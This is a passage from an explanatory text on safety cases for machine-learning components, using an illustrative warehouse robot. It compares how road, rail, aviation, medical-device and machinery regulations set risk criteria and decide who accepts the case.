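The assessor needs enough independence to reject the case. IEC 61508 requires more independence for more critical functions, from a separate person to a separate organisation. But as the Nimrod case shows, an outside organisation does not help if it does not examine the work. The robot's assessor should see the full test log, including failed versions, and be able to run the network on encounters the team has never seen. The assessor's fee should not depend on the verdict. In some industries, according to Buhl and colleagues, the same body reviews the case and makes the decision. Elsewhere, the assessor advises a board or regulator, which can still refuse a system that the assessor would accept.

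The assessor can accept the case, reject it, or accept it with conditions. If the network missed 9 people in 30,000 encounters, the assessor should reject the case as written. The team could submit a new case with a stronger back-up or a slower robot.

Conditions make sense when a restriction removes a specific doubt or when early experience can reduce it. For the robot, the assessor might set these:

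- No robot enters an aisle where people pull trolleys, and a supervisor checks this every shift.
- For the first three months, only five robots run, at half speed.
- Radio tags record every encounter, and an engineer reviews every miss by the network.
- The acceptance expires after three months unless the assessor renews it.

Five robots have about 1,000 encounters in two weeks. If the network misses nobody in those encounters, that alone reduces the worst-case probability from 1 in 20 to 1 in 8,400. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same approach for aircraft. On the first day, engineers need confidence only in the first few aircraft for the first few months, and they can then use that experience to justify more.

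### What reopens it

An acceptance applies to a particular system in particular conditions, so the safety case should state which changes end it. In an example from Buhl and colleagues, the case for a general-purpose model allows for one year of expected improvements from better prompting and tools, and for a limited amount of extra training. Once the model exceeds these allowances, the developer has to prepare a new case. For the robot, the list might look like this:

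| Event | Claims that need another look | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| A robot hits somebody | Every claim that the cause might contradict | The fleet stops |
| Encounters rise to two an hour | The collision rate and each worker's risk | The robots run at half speed |
| Low light exceeds 5.3% of encounters | The network's miss rate | The warehouse restores the lighting |
| The team retrains the network | The miss rate and the back-up's catch rate | The robots keep the old version |

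A single collision does not prove that the claimed rate is wrong. If the rate is correct, the chance of at least one collision in the first year is still 11%, but the chance of two or more is only 0.7%. Investigating the cause of each collision matters more than counting collisions, because even one may reveal a defeater that nobody had considered.

For less serious signals, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues suggest acting only when a drop in confidence persists over a minimum number of observations, so that the system doesn't switch back and forth. They also recommend recording each decision for auditors.

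The claim about the back-up needs to be checked again after the network is retrained, even if the back-up has not changed. Suppose the old network misses 100 people in a million encounters. The back-up catches 99 of them but fails on the other, who is in a dark aisle. The new network misses only ten people, but one of them is still in the dark aisle, so the back-up now catches nine of ten. A team that kept the old figure of 99% would expect one tenth as many collisions from these misses, but the number would stay the same.

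## How road, rail, aviation, medicine and machinery set the criteria

The robot's company chose its own risk rules, and its assessor judged the argument against them. Companies that make cars, trains, aircraft or medical devices have less freedom, because laws and standards settle some of these choices in advance. Sectors differ in who sets the risk criterion and what the developer has to show about the data and the model. They also differ in whether the developer has to write a safety case, and in who accepts the result. (All figures for the robot, and for the shuttle and train below, are illustrative.)

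### Road: an indicative number

Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to get EU approval for fully automated vehicles that serve a predefined area, drive a fixed route between two hubs or park themselves. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), risk is unreasonable if its overall level is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. This is close to positive risk balance, but it would also accept a driverless shuttle exactly as dangerous as a manually driven one.

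The manufacturer defines the acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful drivers, and the state of the art. A footnote gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to an absence of unreasonable risk.

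A figure per vehicle hour doesn't show who bears the risk. The warehouse robots' limits equal 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per robot hour, about 80 times lower than the Commission's figure, yet the most exposed worker is only just within the MEM limit. A shuttle that circles one housing estate all day could concentrate risk on the residents in the same way.

The figure is also very hard to confirm by driving. Supporting it at 95% confidence takes about 30 million hours of driving without a death. The International Energy Agency counted 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report published by The Korea Herald in June 2026. If each drove 4,000 hours a year, the fleet would need 11 months without a death. The EU's small-series scheme allows at most 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year, and 1,500 vehicles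 driving at the same rate would need five years. A manufacturer therefore has to argue for the figure from other evidence before it has a fleet.

### From deaths per hour to a limit for the network

ISO 21448 leaves the choice of risk rule to the manufacturer, who then has to divide the resulting criterion among classes of scenario.

Suppose a shuttle manufacturer adopts the Commission's figure and allots a fifth of it, 2 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour, to pedestrians who cross in the dark. If 1 in 20 collisions with them is fatal, the limit is 4 × 10⁻⁷ such collisions per hour. If someone crosses in front of the shuttle in the dark once every ten hours, that limit equals one collision per 250,000 crossings. Showing with 95% confidence that the shuttle meets it takes about 750,000 crossings without a collision, so most of them would have to be simulated. Only the starting figure comes from the Commission,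 so the approval authority has to check how the manufacturer divided it as carefully as the figure itself.

Some learned components never reach this step because an earlier classification treats them as harmless. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, engineers rate each hazardous event for severity, exposure (how often the situation occurs) and controllability (how easily people can avoid the harm). A table converts these ratings into an integrity level from A to D, or into the label QM (quality management) if the event needs no level.

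Abbaspour and colleagues show how a QM component can still be dangerous. Their example is hands-off driving on divided highways, where a perception system checks whether the road is suitable. If it wrongly accepts a road, drivers may take their hands off the wheel when they need to steer. They classify this event as QM because the driver remains responsible for control, but their ISO 21448 analysis finds that the injuries could be severe and that drivers could not always prevent them. The manufacturer then has to assess the remaining risk against an acceptance criterion.

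The QM label is doubtful because, with their severity and controllability ratings, their own table gives QM only if the situation is uncommon. If it is common, the table gives level A or B. An assessor should therefore ask for the exposure rating before accepting that a perception network needs no integrity level.

### What carmakers have to show about the model

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the model and its operation as well as the data set life cycle that the robot's team could follow. *Output Type Before Quality* lists what several of the specification's clauses require. The safety analysis has to trace how a triggering condition, such as glare, leads through a fault or weakness in the model to an AI error and its effect on the system. The team has to identify what its data set lacks. After release, it has to monitor the component and keep the assurance argument up to date.

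These clauses describe outcomes but leave the method open, so two assessors can expect different evidence. The rubric defines "cause" strictly: engineers can establish one only by working out what would happen if they changed the condition. It notes that other readings would allow more methods. For the robot, a strict assessor might want the same workers filmed with and without glare, while a more lenient one might accept a correlation between glare and misses.

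ISO/TS 5083 (2025) and UL 4600 also cover the vehicle as a whole. ISO/TS 5083 deals with the design, verification and validation of automated driving systems. UL 4600 gives criteria for judging a safety case, but Loba and colleagues note that it gives neither a process nor requirements for constructing the case's argument. They also find that manufacturers' public safety reports often only imply a line of argument. The truck developer Aurora has published a structured set of claims, but not the evidence for them.

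EU type approval requires most of what a safety case contains, but under other names. In the information document, the manufacturer sets out its acceptance criteria, safety concept, choice of scenarios, test results and the uncertainty of those results. The manufacturer also declares that the system is free of unreasonable risk. The approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses all of this.

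The European Commission itself sets limits for quantities that are easy to measure. A vehicle with standing passengers should normally keep its horizontal acceleration below 2.4 m/s², and a vehicle that has to stop because of a failure should aim to brake at no more than 4 m/s². The annex that sets these limits has none for how often the vehicle may overlook a pedestrian.

### Valet parking: pass or fail

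*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) is a first step towards lifting the small-series cap for cars that park themselves, and it adds specific tests. The car may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its path in the direction of travel. The approval authority, not the manufacturer, sets the pass and fail criteria.

One group of tests places a small object in the car's path in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp. The car must detect it and stop. Even if these positions were a random sample of real encounters, eight successes would show only that the failure rate is below 31%, at 95% confidence. The tests can reveal that a car cannot detect objects over the top of a ramp, but they provide almost no evidence about rare misses.

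Letting the manufacturer specify the object is also a weakness. The regulation defines the object as the smallest vulnerable road user that the car "is able to detect and react to", so a manufacturer whose network overlooked crawling toddlers could choose a taller child for the test. The duty to avoid all collisions would still cover toddlers, and the authority can demand extra scenarios, so an alert official could add one with a crawling toddler. The equivalent in the warehouse would be letting the robot's developer decide whether to include kneeling people in the test.

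### The UN rules and the careful driver

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle regulations, lists them as UN Regulation No. 185, which covers cars, buses, vans, trucks and some light vehicles.

The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. Under the 1958 agreement, a vehicle approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. The United States, Canada and China are not party to that agreement and voted under the 1998 one, which has no mutual recognition of approvals. UN News (2026) reported that the rules would enter into force in about a month, but an official of the responsible working party told AFP he expected January 2027. January is more plausible for Regulation No. 185, since parties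 to the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object.

These rules explicitly require a safety case. Manufacturers must also run an audited safety management system, test the vehicles in simulation, on tracks and on public roads, and monitor them after release. According to the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass/fail tests.

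The system has to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. That is stricter than a comparison with all drivers. If 40% of road deaths involved a driver who was drunk, speeding or looking at a phone, leaving those drivers out would cut the permitted rate by roughly 40%. (The 40% is illustrative.)

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* proposes that each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept, with no single approach considered better. One manufacturer could compare its crash rate with accident statistics. Another could simulate a model driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds and require the vehicle to avoid every crash that this driver would avoid. A vehicle could pass the second test and still drive into wet concrete if the simulated scenarios did not include it. An authority that accepts both approaches will find it hard to compare the two manufacturers'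 vehicles.

### Rail: a limit for each function

Rail has the most explicit numerical criteria. EU Regulation 402/2013 on risk assessment gives the company proposing a change three ways to show that a risk is acceptable: follow recognised codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one already in use, or estimate the risk explicitly. A 2015 amendment added design targets for explicit estimation. A function whose failure could lead directly to an accident with multiple deaths may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. If the accident would typically affect very few people but kill at least one, the limit is once in 10 million hours.

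EN 50126 sets out the process for managing risks over a railway system's life, and EN 50129 requires a safety case for safety-related electronic systems. An independent assessment body reviews the risk assessment, and an authority decides whether a vehicle may run.

These targets do not fit a trained model well, because the calculation covers only random hardware failures, while a development process suited to the target deals with design mistakes. A model's failure to detect a person on the track would count towards the limit only if part of that limit were allocated to AI errors, as Braband and Schäbe propose.

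Suppose that once every 10,000 operating hours, a driverless train meets a person it could still avoid hitting. If the limit of once in 10 million hours applied to missed people, the network could miss 1 in 1,000 of the people in these encounters. That is ten times more lenient than the robot's limit, because the robot meets people far more often. The team would have to justify the encounter rate and show that the train can stop within the distance at which the network detects people.

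The German research project safe.trAIn, which Siemens led from 2022, worked on this problem for driverless regional trains that use AI to detect obstacles. *Landscape of AI Safety Concerns* (Schnitzer and colleagues, 2024) applies to such a train a method that starts from a list of known AI weaknesses, such as training data that do not represent real operation. The team turns each relevant weakness into checkable requirements and collects evidence that the system meets them. The list helps with the problem of omitted properties in TR 5469, but the team still has to choose the thresholds. The project was research, so it does not show that an authority would accept the resulting safety case.

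### Aviation: strict limits and learning assurance

For large aeroplanes, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ties the permitted failure rate to the consequences. A failure that would destroy the aircraft may occur at most once in a billion flight hours on average, and no single failure may cause it. The limit is once in 10 million hours for hazardous failures and once in 100,000 hours for major ones, which noticeably reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload.

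Aviation engineers follow DO-178C for conventional software rather than assigning it a failure rate. The standard's objectives become more numerous and stricter as the consequences of a software error get worse. EASA's concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, adds what it calls learning assurance. Developers define the operational design domain, derive data requirements from it, keep the test data independent of the training data, and provide evidence of generalisation and robustness. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, and leaves more autonomous systems for later.

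In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation. SAE and EUROCAE, two bodies that write aviation standards, have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324.

The severity scale gives designers a good reason to keep a network out of functions whose failure would be most dangerous. Demonstrating a rate of one failure in 100,000 hours takes 300,000 flight hours without a failure, which a fleet of 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours each can provide in a year. For one failure in a billion hours, the same fleet would need 10,000 years. A camera network that advises a pilot during landing may therefore be feasible when one that lands the aircraft alone is not.

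EASA approves an aircraft design after the manufacturer has shown that it complies with each applicable requirement. This produces a great deal of evidence but not necessarily one overall argument. In air traffic control, by contrast, EU Regulation 2017/373 requires a provider that changes its systems to support the safety of the change with a complete, documented and valid argument, which is effectively a safety case.

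### Medicine: a target for the device and a plan for its updates

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets no general limit on how often medical AI may be wrong. The manufacturer proposes performance targets for a particular device and use, and the agency weighs the risks against the benefits. FDA reviewers have recommended safety cases for infusion pumps but do not generally require them.

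IDx-DR is a good example because its targets and results are public. The software checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a specialist. In a trial published in 2018, Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites and could analyse the results for 819. An independent reading centre supplied the correct diagnoses. The company had set targets of 85% for sensitivity, the share of people with the disease that the software detects, and 82.5% for specificity, the share of people without the disease that it clears.

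The software reached 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and the FDA permitted its sale in April 2018. The sensitivity estimate was above the target, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the trial did not show with 95% confidence that the true sensitivity was above the target. This would not be enough for the robot, whose team has to show with 95% confidence that it meets its limit.

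IDx-DR also misses about one person in eight, while the robot's network may miss only one in 10,000. The difference is reasonable because the disease usually progresses slowly, people who test negative come back for another test in a year, and many would otherwise have no eye examination at all. The robot, by contrast, hits a worker within seconds if both the network and the back-up miss her.

Since 2022, US law has also let manufacturers agree future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Without one, a manufacturer has to make a new submission for any significant change, which discourages retraining. FDA guidance from December 2024 describes the plan's three parts:

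- A description of the planned modifications.
- A protocol for carrying them out, which covers data, retraining, performance evaluation and the release of updates. It includes the acceptance criteria.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the modifications, and of how the risks will be controlled.

If an update stays within the plan and meets the criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission. The plan does not cover updates that fail the criteria.

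The robot's team could use the same idea for winter jackets. Its plan might allow retraining with images of new clothing but not a change of camera. A new version would have to get through 30,000 fresh encounters without a miss, and the back-up would have to catch at least 99% of the people the new network missed in provoked tests. The assessor would approve these rules once, before anyone knew how an update had performed.

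If a team tests many versions, one will eventually pass by chance, so the plan should limit the number of attempts or require more confidence from each. It should also compare every update with the version the assessor originally accepted, so that small losses cannot add up unnoticed.

### Machinery: when does a function evolve?

The warehouse robot is a machine, so a manufacturer selling it in the EU has to follow the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which is due to apply from 20 January 2027. The manufacturer must assess the risks and reduce them in line with the state of the art, but the regulation sets no tolerable rate of injury or death.

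ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, requires performance level d for the detection of people. Under ISO 13849-1, this corresponds to between one dangerous failure per million hours and one per 10 million. The robot's limit of one uncaught miss per million hours is at the edge of this range, but the two figures measure different things. The performance level covers failures of control system parts. A network can place a worker at 6 metres instead of 2 without any part failing, so meeting level d would not show that the network detects people well enough.

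The regulation deals with learning mainly through the phrase "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". If a safety function has such behaviour and uses machine learning, the manufacturer must involve a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, in certifying it. The risk assessment must cover how the behaviour is meant to evolve. The machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. For software-based safety systems, the manufacturer must also enable the recording of data on safety-related decisions, with each record kept for a year.

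It is unclear whether the depth network is self-evolving in this sense. The team trained the network but froze its weights before the final test, as TR 5469 requires for such a function. On a narrow reading, only a network that keeps learning in service is self-evolving, so the robot's network would not need the special procedure. A wider reading, which includes any safety function whose behaviour comes from training, would fit the problem better, because most of the difficulties with the network remain after freezing, including the missing specification and the unpredictable errors. A cautious manufacturer would involve a notified body under either reading.

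The EU has postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

### The sectors compared

| Sector | Risk criterion | Data and model | Safety case | Who accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road, EU | No worse than manual driving; 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour as an indication | Scenarios, results and their uncertainty | In effect | Approval authority |
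| Road, UN | Competent and careful driver | Simulation, track and road tests | Required | Approval authority, under the 1958 agreement |
| Rail, EU | 10⁻⁹ or 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, by severity | Process suited to the target | Required | Assessment body, then an authority |
| Aviation, EU | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for catastrophic failures | Learning assurance, in guidance | For air traffic control | EASA |
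| Medicine, US | Targets for each device | Performance evidence, with optional plans for updates | Seldom | FDA |
| Machinery, EU | Manufacturer's risk assessment | Limits on behaviour, records of decisions | Not required | Notified body for self-evolving safety functions |

Rail and aviation rules set numerical targets. The UN's road rules and the EU's machinery rules mostly set the process and leave the manufacturer to argue for a threshold. The EU's rules for driverless vehicles set a number but let manufacturers replace it.

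In rail and aviation, the fixed numerical limits apply to a function or a failure condition, and engineers handle design errors through the development process. The developer therefore still has to derive a limit for the network. Of the cases here, only IDx-DR had a published target for the learned component's own error rate, even though medicine has no general numerical limit.
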